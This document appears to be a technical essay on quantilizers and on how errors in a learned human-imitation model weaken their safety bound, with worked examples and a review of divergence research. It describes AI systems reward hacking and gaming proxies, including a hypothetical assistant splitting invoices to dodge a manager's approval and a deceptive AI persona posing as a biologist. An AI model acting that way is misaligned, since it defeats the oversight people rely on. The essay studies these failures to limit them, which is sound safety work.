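# Testing a learned imitator's probabilities on the high-utility actions an optimizer would choose

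## Quantilizers, imitators and the probabilities that matter

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing an artificial agent's actions. The agent scores the actions that people might take in its situation, keeps the top-scoring fraction, and picks one of those at random, favouring the ones people take more often. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the rule in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. The paper appears in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, AAAI's collection of papers from a 2016 workshop. Taylor wanted an agent that does better at a task than people usually do, without choosing plans that no person would consider.

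The rule requires the probability that people would take each action. Nobody knows these probabilities, so in practice a model trained on human behaviour estimates them. Safety then depends on how accurate the model is about a small number of unusual, high-scoring actions.

### What goes wrong at the top of a ranking

An optimizer ranks actions by a score called its utility function, U, and a maximizer takes the action with the highest U. U rarely captures everything people care about, so the highest-scoring action can be a bad one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists less dramatic cases that have already happened. In one, an agent learned to play a boat-racing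 game by circling a single boost for points and never finished the race. In another, simulated creatures selected for speed evolved to grow large legs and fall over. Researchers now usually call this reward hacking, which *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines as behaviour that raises the proxy reward (the score the designers optimize) while lowering the true reward (the score they would be happy to optimize).

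U can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the action a maximizer picks. Suppose U overrates actions by at most one point on average across the things people ordinarily do. An action that people take once in ten thousand times can then be overrated by as much as ten thousand points, because it adds only one point to the average. *Another view of quantilizers*, a short post on Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize it), makes this argument with the example of a paperclip factory. Across ordinary factories, higher output tends to go along with usefulness to the owner, but a factory with extremely high output is probably bad for its owner. Maximizing U leads to such cases. The post shows that if an adversary chooses the errors in U, the cautious choice is a quantilizer.

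### The rule and its bound, worked by hand

The human distribution, H, gives the true probabilities with which the relevant people would take each action in a given situation. H is the ideal base distribution, the distribution the agent starts from. A quantilizer also needs a number q between 0 and 1. It sorts the actions by U, goes down the list from the top until it has collected a share q of H's probability, and samples from that share. The actions in that share form the high-utility set. With q = 0.1, the agent samples from the top tenth of what people do. With q = 1, it imitates people, and as q shrinks towards zero, it turns into a maximizer over the actions people might take.

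Since the agent keeps a share q of the probability and scales it up to a total of 1, it multiplies the probability of each action in the set by 1/q. An action that straddles the cut-off gets less than that, and everything below gets nothing. So if Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability for action a,

Q(a) ≤ H(a)/q for every action a.

The safety guarantee follows in one line. Let c(a) be the harm an action does that U leaves out, and assume only that it is never negative. Multiply both sides of the inequality by c(a) and add up over all actions:

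expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under H.

The main attraction of the idea is that nobody has to know what c is, because the bound holds for every non-negative cost at once, including harms the designers never thought of. In MIRI's numerical statement of the same result, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

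In an invented example of the arithmetic, an agent has to reduce a company's backlog of support tickets, and U is the number of tickets it closes. The "harm" column gives the harm that U doesn't measure, in arbitrary units.

| Action | U | Harm | H | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close every ticket unread with a script | 100 | 100 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Send one stock reply to similar tickets | 60 | 2 | 9% | 45% | 90% | 0 |
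| Work through the oldest tickets | 40 | 1 | 30% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Answer tickets as they arrive | 30 | 1 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call a meeting about the backlog | 5 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected U | | | 31.4 | 52 | 64 | 100 |
| Expected harm | | | 1.88 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 100 |
| Bound on expected harm | | | | 9.4 | 18.8 | none |

For q = 0.1, the script and the stock reply together make up exactly the top tenth of H, so both become ten times as likely. For q = 0.2, they fill only half the share, and the agent takes the other half from the third action, which straddles the cut-off. The 0.1-quantilizer closes about twice as many tickets as people do and causes about six times the harm. This may or may not be worthwhile, but the increase in harm is limited, unlike the maximizer's. The limit loosens quickly as q falls. At q = 0.01, the script fills the whole share by itself, so the quantilizer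 does the same thing as the maximizer.

A quantilizer gets the most expected utility of any rule that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is for people. It does this by raising the probabilities of the best actions to that limit, starting from the top, until the probabilities add up to 1.

The guarantee limits a quantilizer's expected harm to 1/q times the human average, so it doesn't help if people themselves do a lot of harm on average. It also covers only a single choice. An agent that quantilizes afresh at each of three steps with q = 0.1 can make some sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely as people would, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Finally, the guarantee requires the cost to be non-negative. Carey shows that a quantilizer has no guarantee if the part of the designers' wishes missing from U can be arbitrarily good as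 well as arbitrarily bad. The human average can then look acceptable because large benefits among the low-scoring actions offset large harms among the high-scoring ones, but a quantilizer chooses only from the high-scoring actions and so loses those benefits.

### A model in place of the people

The discussion so far has taken H as given, as a column of five round numbers in the table. For a real agent, an action might be a page of text or a program, and H would have to include a probability for every possible action in the exact situation the agent faces. People supply only samples from H, often just one per situation. An action that one person in a million would take appears, on average, once in a million samples from the same situation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post that expands on part of Taylor's paper, explains that we want a distribution we could sample from many times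 without ever getting a bad output, but we don't know how to write one down.

Following Taylor, the post instead proposes training a generative model, the imitator M, on the actions that people take. M assigns a probability to every possible action, including those no one has ever taken. A large language model is such an imitator for written text, and a prompt can narrow it to people who have a particular task. A developer can then approximate a quantilizer without writing down any distribution by drawing 1,000 actions from M, sorting them by U, and choosing at random among the best 100.

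The replacement introduces an error that the original bound does not cover. Carey, who built quantilizers from recorded human play, writes that the theoretical guarantee might fail in practice because the base distribution itself is not available and because a trained quantilizer only approximates the distribution it should sample from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes one way the imitator's error could become dangerous. A model that has learned from a great deal of text can play many characters, including some that are not people. As an agent draws more samples and keeps only the best, it becomes more likely to end up with the output of such a character, for example a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. That output does not come from a human biologist, so its probability may be close to zero under H but not under M.

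### Best-of-n and KL regularization

Two relatives of the quantilizer are much more widely used, and both also start from a base distribution and move towards higher scores.

Best-of-n, the simpler of the two, draws n actions from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, the best of 64 samples beat a version trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward). The method is still common. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) describe a typical pipeline that samples candidate responses, rejects those that a safety model classifies as unsafe, and ranks the rest with a reward model.

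KL regularization is a way of training an optimizer to stay close to its base. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which for two distributions P and R is

KL(P‖R) = the sum over actions of P(a) × log(P(a)/R(a)).

This is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over actions sampled from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The order of the two distributions matters, because an action that P never takes adds nothing to the sum, however wrong R is about it. A KL-regularized optimizer looks for the distribution P that maximizes

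expected U under P − β × KL(P‖base),

where β sets the price of moving away. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known solution: P(a) is proportional to base(a) × exp(U(a)/β). A developer can also fix a KL budget, the largest divergence allowed, in place of a price. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, wrote that all cutting-edge language models of the time were reinforcement learners regularized in this way to a purely predictive model, and they count quantilization as a closely related approach.

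KL divergence puts the methods on one scale. For a quantilizer it is log(1/q), because every action in the high-utility set becomes exactly 1/q times as likely. (The divergence is somewhat lower if one action straddles the cut-off.) For best-of-n the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers have treated this as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound along with others for related measures of distance. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n draws almost never repeat, as with long texts. It can greatly overestimate the divergence when there are few possible outputs. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

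Best-of-n roughly resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/n. In the ticket example, the best of ten draws from H is the script 9.6% of the time, against 10% for the 0.1-quantilizer. Like the quantilizer, best-of-n can make an action at most n times as likely as its base does. Its divergence from H in this example is 1.25 nats, compared with 1.40 from the formula and 2.30 for the quantilizer. Larger divergences require many more samples. OpenAI calculates that best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to match the roughly 10 nats that its reinforcement learning typically reached before true quality began to fall.

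KL regularization puts no such ceiling on individual actions. In the ticket example with β = 20, the resulting policy's KL divergence from H is only 0.63 nats, much less than the 0.1-quantilizer's, but it makes the script almost 20 times as likely as people do. KL divergence is an average over actions, so it can stay small even when one action becomes much more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, so that enormous overestimates are rare but not vanishingly so, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores under a KL penalty with almost no gain in true utility.

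### Typical actions or chosen ones

All three methods multiply the base distribution's probabilities for high-scoring actions. In practice the base distribution is M, so they also multiply any errors M makes in those probabilities.

In the ticket example, suppose M matches H except that it gives the script 5% where people give it 1%, and takes the difference from "answer tickets as they arrive". The overweighting ratio for the script, M's probability divided by H's, is 5. The usual check on an imitator is its held-out log-likelihood, the average log-probability it gives to human actions it was not trained on. M scores about 0.026 nats below a perfect imitator, so it gives people's real actions about 2.6% less probability than it should, on a geometric average. But a 0.1-quantilizer that starts from M runs the script half the time, and its expected harm is 51, above the bound of 18.8 computed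 from H.

The two numbers differ so much because they average over different actions. Tests on training and held-out data evaluate M on what people do, while the optimizer's distance from M is an average over what the optimizer does. Cohen and colleagues point out that an imitator can be close to the people it learned from, and an optimizer close to the imitator, while the optimizer remains arbitrarily far from the people. Wachi and colleagues similarly find that a safety filter's average accuracy does not determine how safe the top-ranked output will be.

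An evaluator can measure an imitator's fidelity on typical human actions or on the actions that an optimizer will pick. Typical actions are easy to test because the data are a by-product of training. An optimizer-targeted test searches for actions with high U, then checks whether M gives them more probability than people do. This tests the more relevant actions, but the comparison is harder because most of them have little or no human data.

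## How much overweighting the safety bound can bear

No imitator will match people's probabilities exactly, so a tester needs to know how much M can overweight the high-scoring actions before the quantilizer's guarantee stops being useful. The tester can find this limit by repeating the proof of the guarantee with M in place of H.

### The tolerated ratio

A quantilizer that starts from M makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as M does, so Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q. M(a) is the same thing as H(a) multiplied by the overweighting ratio, M(a)/H(a). Multiplying by the cost and adding up over actions gives

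expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × the average under H of (overweighting ratio × cost).

So an error counts in proportion to the harm the action does. M can overweight a harmless action a thousandfold and add nothing to the bound. But the tester doesn't know the cost function, and has to allow for the possibility that M overweights the most harmful actions the most. Suppose the ratio is at most r for every action in the high-utility set, which here means the top fraction q of M. The quantilizer never acts outside that set, so

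expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (r/q) × expected cost under H.

A ratio of r loosens the guarantee as much as dividing q by r would. In the ticket example, where M overweights the script by a factor of 5, a 0.1-quantilizer has the guarantee that a 0.02-quantilizer would have with the true H. The bound on expected harm rises from 18.8 to 94, and the actual expected harm of 51 is within it. The developer could restore the old guarantee by raising q to 0.5, but the agent would then choose from the top half of what M does, and the ratio would have to stay below 5 across that larger set.

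To set the pass mark, a developer chooses the largest acceptable multiple, K, of the human expected cost. Then r can be at most K × q. With q = 0.01 and K = 200, M may overweight by at most a factor of 2.

The bound still covers harms that nobody has listed, which is the reason to compare M with people. MIRI discusses an agent that might build a maximizer and hand it the task. A quantilizer will avoid this plan as long as the plan is very improbable under its base distribution. If M gives the plan 1,000 times the probability that people do, the protection is 1,000 times weaker, whether or not the tester has thought of the plan.

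The derivation again assumes that the cost is never negative. Carey extends the original guarantee to actions that can also bring hidden benefits, up to a limit b. Repeating that argument with M adds b × (r/q − 1) to the bound, so overweighting weakens the guarantee more when U also omits large benefits.

### An assistant that splits invoices

Suppose an AI assistant in a company's accounts office has to pay a supplier's invoice for $12,000. A manager must approve any payment above $10,000, and U rewards prompt payment. The assistant could split the invoice into two for $6,000 each and pay both at once, which would score very well. Clerks in this situation split the invoice once in a million times. M gives splitting a probability of one in a thousand, perhaps because fraud cases and auditing manuals describe the trick much more often than clerks use it. The quantilizer has q = 0.01.

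| | Starting from H | Starting from M |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of splitting in the base distribution | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest probability after quantilizing | 0.01% | 10% |

The overweighting ratio is 1,000. These are the highest possible figures because they assume that splitting scores above the cut-off.

Suppose the company can accept a split invoice in one decision out of 1,000. With q = 0.01, M's probability must then be at most one in 100,000, so M can overweight the action by at most a factor of 10. M's actual probability is one in 1,000, which is 100 times too high. The quantilizer would meet the company's limit only if q were raised to 1, where it simply imitates.

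This last calculation uses the tolerated rate, q and M's probability, and uses H only to express the result as a ratio. Testers can therefore skip the human comparison for actions they already know are unacceptable, but they need it for high-scoring actions that nobody has thought to forbid.

### A small set of very bad errors

Nobody can check the ratio for every action. It is more realistic to show that the ratio is at most r except on a set of actions to which M gives a total probability d. The quantilizer can multiply d by 1/q, so these exceptional actions can make up as much as d/q of its choices. Split invoices are such a set, with d = 0.001. If d is as large as q, the quantilizer might choose only the exceptional actions.

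Researchers in differential privacy, who limit how much one person's data can change a program's output, work with the same pair of numbers. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) defines an "approximate" largest ratio. In the notation used here, it is the smallest r for which

M(A) ≤ r × H(A) + d for every set of actions A.

Dividing by q gives the quantilizer's version: it chooses from A with probability at most (r × H(A) + d)/q.

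The exceptional probability d needs a much stricter standard than the ratio r. The privacy literature allows a fairly large ratio but requires a very small exceptional probability because, as *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) explains, the exception permits a complete breach of privacy with that probability. For a quantilizer, nothing limits the ratio within the exceptional set, so the actions there might be ones that people would never take. A developer might accept r = 5. But if the agent may take an action from the exceptional set in at most one decision in 1,000, then d has to be below q/1,000, or one in 100,000 when q is 0.01.

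Both allowances come out of the same total. In the invoice example, suppose people do anything seriously harmful once in a million times, and the company accepts one such decision in 1,000. With r = 5, the ordinary overweighting can use up half of that one in 1,000, so d can be at most five in a million.

### Sets of actions as the unit

When an action is a page of text, both H and M give any particular page a tiny probability, and the ratio between them is close to meaningless because small errors in each word compound. If M gives every token (a word or part of a word) 1% too much probability, it overweights a 500-token text by a factor of about 145. It may underweight another wording of the same plan just as badly, but the difference doesn't matter for safety because the two texts do the same thing. The tester should instead add up M's probability over all the ways of splitting the invoice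 and compare the total with how often people split invoices at all.

The same compounding affects agents that act in steps. A ratio of 2 at each of ten steps can become a ratio of 1,024 for the whole sequence. To guarantee a ratio of at most 10 over twenty steps, the tester would have to hold each step's ratio to about 1.12 or less.

Grouping actions can hide an error. The ratio for a set is an average of its members' ratios, weighted by how often people take each action, so it can never exceed the largest ratio in the set. Van Erven and Harremoës prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) that the largest ratio over all sets equals the largest ratio over single outcomes, and that merging outcomes never increases the measured difference between two distributions. A test on sets can therefore miss an overweighted action, but if a set is overweighted, at least one of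 its members is too. Suppose the tester groups all unusual payment methods together. People use one of them once in 1,000 times and M does so twice in 1,000, so the ratio is 2. Split invoices, with their ratio of 1,000, could still be in this group if M is accurate about the rest.

If every action in a group does the same harm, the bound requires only the group's ratio. So the tester should group actions by their effects on the world, and split any group that mixes routine actions with harmful ones before trusting its ratio.

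### Errors below the cut-off, and good actions that M neglects

M's errors in dividing probability among the actions below the cut-off don't affect a quantilizer. In the ticket example, M could swap the probabilities of answering tickets as they arrive (40%) and calling a meeting (20%) without changing the 0.1-quantilizer's behavior. This harmless error lowers M's average log-probability on human actions by 0.14 nats, about five times as much as the overweighted script that raised expected harm to 51.

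The cut-off depends on U and q, so a developer who changes either has to test again. For other optimizers, the cut-off is less sharp or absent. The best of 100 draws falls outside the top 5% of the base distribution about 0.6% of the time, and a KL-regularized optimizer has no cut-off.

M can also give good high-scoring actions too little probability. Suppose that phoning the manager for immediate approval scores even better than splitting the invoice, and that 2% of clerks do it. A 0.01-quantilizer based on H then always phones the manager. If M gives phone calls only 0.5%, they make up only half of the 1% that the quantilizer samples from, so the cut-off drops and it can split invoices. Underweighting alone can raise a harmful action's probability from zero to H(a)/q, but no higher.

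The effect is worse for an agent that uses a fixed standard instead of a fixed share. Suppose an agent draws from M until it finds an action that closes at least 60 tickets. With accurate probabilities, it runs the script 10% of the time. If M assigns the script the correct probability but assigns the stock reply 1% when people send it 9% of the time, the agent runs the script half the time. The share of draws that meet the standard falls from 10% to 2%, so the agent selects as hard as a 0.02-quantilizer. A KL-regularized optimizer has the same weakness because it rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, which shifts some of the probability missing from good actions to harmful ones.

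Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this kind of error because it limits how well best-of-n can do. Their coverage profile is the share of the data, here human actions, to which a model gives at most 1/N of the true probability. They prove that, for N of at least e,

coverage profile at N ≤ KL(H‖M) / log(N/e).

If KL(H‖M) is 1 nat, for example, M can underweight at most 17% of what people do by a factor of 1,000.

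The inequality holds for any two distributions, so we can exchange H and M to limit overweighting. M's total probability for actions that it overweights by a factor of r or more is then at most KL(M‖H)/log(r/e). That total is the d of the exceptional set. In the invoice example, if M is otherwise accurate, the formula gives 0.1%, which is M's actual probability of splitting. But the formula requires KL(M‖H), and training an imitator on human actions reduces KL(H‖M). Chen and colleagues also point out that in general neither KL divergence nor the coverage profile can be estimated, because both depend on the unknown true probabilities. The exception is a model trained to copy another model whose probabilities are available.

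### Why closeness to people does not pass to the optimizer

Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergence, unlike distance on a map, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. So even if M is close to people and the optimizer is close to M, that doesn't guarantee the optimizer is close to people.

The proof needs only one yes-or-no choice, in which people never take a certain action, M takes it with a small probability, say one in 1,000, and the optimizer copies M exactly. Then KL(optimizer‖M) is zero, and KL(H‖M) is about 0.001 nats, since M gives people's real choice a probability of 0.999. But KL(optimizer‖H) is infinite, however small M's probability for the action, because the optimizer sometimes takes it and people never do.

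For any optimizer with distribution P, the relation between the divergences is

KL(P‖H) = KL(P‖M) + the average under P of log(M(a)/H(a)).

A KL budget limits KL(P‖M) but not the average log overweighting ratio. Training M doesn't limit that average either. Cohen and colleagues note that a small KL(H‖M) is typically all we can expect from training. An error on split invoices adds about a thousandth of a nat to KL(H‖M), because clerks almost never split invoices.

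Even KL(P‖H), the divergence a developer would most like to know, rises only slightly in response to this error. If splitting is above the cut-off and M is accurate about everything else, the quantilizer's divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, from M and about 5.3 nats from H. The difference is only 0.7 nats, even though the quantilizer now splits invoices 100,000 times as often as people do and the original guarantee allowed at most 100 times.

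Rényi divergence is a family of measures that can give more weight to the largest ratios. For an order α other than 1, the divergence of P from R is

D_α(P‖R) = (1/(α − 1)) × log of the sum over actions of P(a)^α × R(a)^(1−α).

This becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio P(a)/R(a) as α grows without limit. Van Erven and Harremoës show that it never decreases as the order α rises. In the invoice example, the same error makes M's divergence from H negligible at order 1 (0.006 nats) and enormous at infinite order (6.9 nats, which is log 1,000), with values of 0.69 at order 2 and 6.1 at order 10.

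At infinite order the missing inequality comes back in a usable form. *Renyi Differential Privacy* proves, for orders above 1, that

D_α(P‖H) ≤ D_α(P‖M) + D_∞(M‖H).

The last term is log r when r is the largest overweighting ratio. A quantilizer that doesn't split an action at its cut-off has divergence log(1/q) from M at every order, so its largest log-ratio to H is at most log(1/q) + log r, the logarithm of the same factor r/q. Cohen and colleagues propose a theoretical imitator whose probabilities would never exceed the demonstrator's, which would make r equal to 1.

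A bound on the divergence at a finite order also helps, but less for rarer actions. With a divergence of 0.1 at order 10, a probability of one half can rise to at most 0.586, and a probability of one in a million to at most 4.36 in a million, so the tester would have to allow for r = 4.36 for the rarer event.

An agent that maximizes expected U minus a penalty on its Rényi divergence from the base is a KL-regularized optimizer when the divergence has order 1 and a quantilizer when the order is infinite. Orders in between give compromises between the two, which may still make some actions much more likely than the base does.

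### Carey's experiments with cloned quantilizers

In 2019 Carey tried quantilization on recorded human play in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that a reinforcement learner could exploit:

| Task | Proxy reward | What the designer wanted | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a hopping robot | Forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
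| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to predict the players' actions in those demonstrations, a method called behavioural cloning. The results cover q from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs for each setting, and also include a plain imitator and a reinforcement learner.

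The reinforcement learners exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. These results don't match the theory's prediction. The guarantee applies only in Pinball, where the part of the true reward missing from the proxy can only be a penalty.

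Carey names two sources of error that might explain such gaps, limited samples and an approximate network, and the sample sizes suggest that both could be serious. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 episodes in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Pinball. The one clear success was in Hopper, where the network had the most data, but with only three tasks, the link to sample size is a guess. The experiments compared rewards and did not measure how much the networks overweighted any action, so they can't show what ratio a quantilizer tolerates in practice.

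A quantilizer built on a language model filters after training, whereas Carey filtered the human data first and cloned what remained, so no later search could select the network's mistakes. If the network wrongly gives an action a probability of one in 1,000, Carey's agent takes it once in 1,000 times. A developer who trains M first and then keeps the best 1% of its actions can turn the same mistake into one decision in ten. Filtering first avoids that multiplication but needs a lot of human data, since keeping 100 demonstrations at q = 0.01 takes 10,000.

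## What averages over held-out human data can and cannot show

A good enough held-out log-likelihood would rule out dangerous overweighting by an imitator. Developers already compute this score to track training, so relying on it would greatly reduce the work of testing. But for long texts, the score would have to be far better than the models in the experiments below achieve, and a tester could not tell whether a model had reached it.

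### How a split invoice affects the score

The score averages the log-probabilities M gave to what people did. M's probabilities for other actions affect the score only indirectly. Because M's probabilities add up to 1, any probability it gives to actions people never take leaves less for the actions they do take, and those then score slightly lower.

In the invoice example, the clerks' probability of splitting is one in a million, and M's is 1,000 times that. This error raises M's average loss least if M takes the extra probability evenly from all other actions. The table compares M with a perfect imitator in that case, over 100,000 held-out decisions.

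| | Expected cases | M's score per case, relative to a perfect imitator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk does something else | 99,999.9 | −0.0010 nats | −99.95 |
| Clerk splits the invoice | 0.1 | +6.9 nats | +0.69 |
| All decisions | 100,000 | −0.00099 nats | −99.26 |

A thousandfold overweighting can raise M's log loss by as little as 0.001 nats per decision. There is only about a 10% chance that the data contain even one split invoice. If they do, that invoice improves M's score relative to a perfect imitator's, because M gave it 1,000 times the probability that the perfect imitator would have. The gain offsets M's losses on about 6,900 ordinary decisions.

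A tester is unlikely to notice a loss of 0.001 nats. If M's log-probabilities vary between decisions with a standard deviation of 2 nats, say, the average over 100,000 decisions has a standard error of about 0.006 nats, six times the loss. More data would reduce the noise, but the tester would still have no target to compare the score with, because

expected held-out log-likelihood = −(entropy of H) − KL(H‖M).

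Even a perfect imitator has a loss equal to the entropy of H, because people in the same situation do different things. Nobody knows how large this entropy is, so a score of −3.001 could come from a perfect imitator if the entropy is 3.001 nats, or from the faulty M if it is 3 nats. *Transparency at the Source* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) makes the same point about language. Without the true distribution, nobody can determine the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) that a model could reach.

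Comparing two models on the same decisions cancels the entropy and most of the noise. If a rival model is accurate about split invoices and otherwise similar to M, M's average loss will be consistently 0.001 nats higher. But the size of the gap doesn't indicate its cause. In the ticket example, swapping the probabilities of two low-scoring actions raised the loss by 0.14 nats, 140 times as much, and had no effect on the quantilizer. A rival that learned from the same fraud cases and auditing manuals probably overweights split invoices too, so that error would produce no gap.

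### How low the divergence would have to be

The divergence behind the score does limit overweighting, and for every kind of harmful action at once. Write ε for KL(H‖M), and let A be the set of all actions that people never take. Now record only whether each action falls in A. The data-processing inequality guarantees that merging outcomes like this never increases a KL divergence. After merging, people always give the answer "no", and M gives it with probability 1 − M(A), so the divergence is −log(1 − M(A)). Since this can't exceed ε,

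M(A) ≤ 1 − exp(−ε) ≤ ε.

An imitator with a divergence of 0.001 nats gives at most 0.1% of its probability to things people never do.

Actions that people take very rarely have nearly the same cap. M's total probability on actions that it overweights by a factor of r or more is at most

ε / (1 − (1 + log r)/r).

This cap is about 2.1ε for r = 5, 1.5ε for r = 10 and 1.01ε for r = 1,000. It follows from writing KL(H‖M) as the average under M of f(H(a)/M(a)), where f(x) = x log x − x + 1. f is never negative, and it is at least 1 − (1 + log r)/r for any action that M overweights by a factor of r or more. Chen and colleagues use the same function to prove their bound on underweighting. For the invoice example, the cap gives the same 0.1% as the earlier limit based on KL(M‖H), but it uses the divergence that training reduces.

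But a quantilizer can multiply these probabilities by 1/q, so the cap is useful only if ε is well below q. Meeting the earlier standard of at most one such decision in 1,000 requires ε to be at most q/1,000, or 0.00001 nats for q = 0.01.

A developer can meet the standard when the number of possible actions is small. With ten options in a fixed situation, counting how often people choose each one gives a divergence of roughly 9/(2n) nats after n decisions. About 450,000 decisions would therefore be enough, and a payments company may well have that many.

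Long texts are much harder because the divergence adds up over tokens. For a text of 500 tokens, a total of 0.00001 nats allows 0.00000002 nats per token. Jumelet and Zuidema measured how close a model can get when the true distribution is known. They extracted a probabilistic grammar with 2.5 million rules from a collection of books, used it to generate 7.5 million sentences, and trained small language models on those sentences. The best possible perplexity was 183.1, and a small GPT-2 model reached 192.8. The difference is about 0.05 nats per word, or one nat for a 20-word sentence, at which the cap allows M to put up to 63% of its probability on sentences that the grammar never produces. Even if the difference per word were a thousand times smaller, it would be more than 2,000 times the limit per token for the 500-token text.

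Those models were tiny, with about 13 million parameters, and the cap is a worst case, since most of their divergence may come from harmless errors. But in theory, longer texts also need more training data. Chen and colleagues study a simple family of text models with a single adjustable parameter. They prove that, for any method of choosing a model from the family, there is a data source for which the divergence after n training texts is at least length/(4n) with probability at least one quarter. Even for this one-parameter family, getting down to 0.00001 nats on 500-token texts would then take at least 12.5 million texts.

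The cap also applies to an average over situations. If only one decision in 1,000 involves an invoice above the approval limit, the probability M puts on forbidden actions in those decisions could be 1,000 times the overall ε. An agent that handles only such invoices would face that error in every decision.

A good average can hide a lot of misplaced probability, as it does in a widely used kind of language model. These models write in tokens, and a tokenizer splits every training text into tokens in one fixed way. A model could produce the same text from other tokens, for instance by spelling out a word in fragments, but these token sequences never occur in its training data, so their true probability is exactly zero. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that removing them all lowers the model's KL divergence by exactly −log Z,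 where Z is the probability that the model produces a possible sequence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the removal reduced the average loss on a standard set of newspaper sentences from 161.5 to 160.1 bits. This improvement is less than 1%, but it means that Z is about 0.38, so around 60% of the model's probability was on sequences that can't occur.

The figure is an estimate from 2,000 samples, and the program that detects impossible sequences occasionally makes mistakes. The impossible sequences are also harmless, since they still decode to readable text, but where they occur matters more to a tester. When Vieira and colleagues blocked impossible tokens one by one in the newspaper sentences, the score improved by less than 0.1 bits. Errors that are negligible in a short human sentence evidently add up over the model's own texts, which are longer and different.

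### Where the missing probability goes

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) were early to measure over- and underweighting directly, sequence by sequence. The true probabilities of sequences in real language are unknown, so they trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to learn. The true probability of any sequence in this artificial language is the one GPT-2 computes for it. They then trained new models on a million sequences from the language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sequences. They measured error as the logarithm of the overweighting ratio.

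The new models gave most of the fresh sequences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer ones. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because the log-ratio averaged over true samples equals −KL(H‖M), which is never positive. The dependence on rarity is more informative, and it persisted with more data. When LeBrun and colleagues increased the training set to 30 million sequences, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off. A medium GPT-2 became almost perfectly accurate on the smaller training set of one million sequences after about five passes, so its accuracy on training data did not reveal the problem.

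To find where the missing probability had gone, they damaged the test sequences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing random tokens, up to 30 times each. They scored the resulting 15 million sequences with the medium GPT-2 trained on 30 million sequences. The model gave lightly damaged sequences roughly the right probability, but gave too much to more heavily damaged ones and to strings of random tokens. The larger training set had improved the medium GPT-2's perplexity from 25.4 to 21.6, so anyone judging by that average alone would have thought the model was a clearly better imitator.

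For a quantilizer, this experiment supports only part of the worry. Scrambled sentences are usually useless, so a sensible U ranks them below the cut-off, where they do no harm. They become dangerous if U is a learned score with strange errors. The experiment doesn't test whether a model overweights fluent, effective and harmful plans. LeBrun and colleagues caution that their artificial language is probably less structured than a natural one. However, they expected it to be easier to learn than a real language because the learner and the source were the same kind of model.

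The models were small by current standards, and later evidence from larger ones is mixed. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, studied the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a public training set. Izzo counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 strings from that set and compared these frequencies with the model's predictions, using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The match was almost perfect for 20% of the strings, with a distance of at most 0.0056. Agreement generally improved with model size and training, but the steadily falling average loss concealed a long tail of strings for which the two distributions had almost nothing in common.

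A mismatch in this comparison may not be an error, because a string may occur too rarely for its counts to be reliable, and a good model should generalize beyond them. Izzo chose the sample to include many repeated strings, so the 20% doesn't describe ordinary text. The comparison still shows that an "almost perfect" match can be loose by a quantilizer's standards. A distance of 0.0056 allows the model to put 0.56% of its probability on tokens that never followed the string. If an action were a single token, a 0.01-quantilizer could choose those tokens more than half the time.

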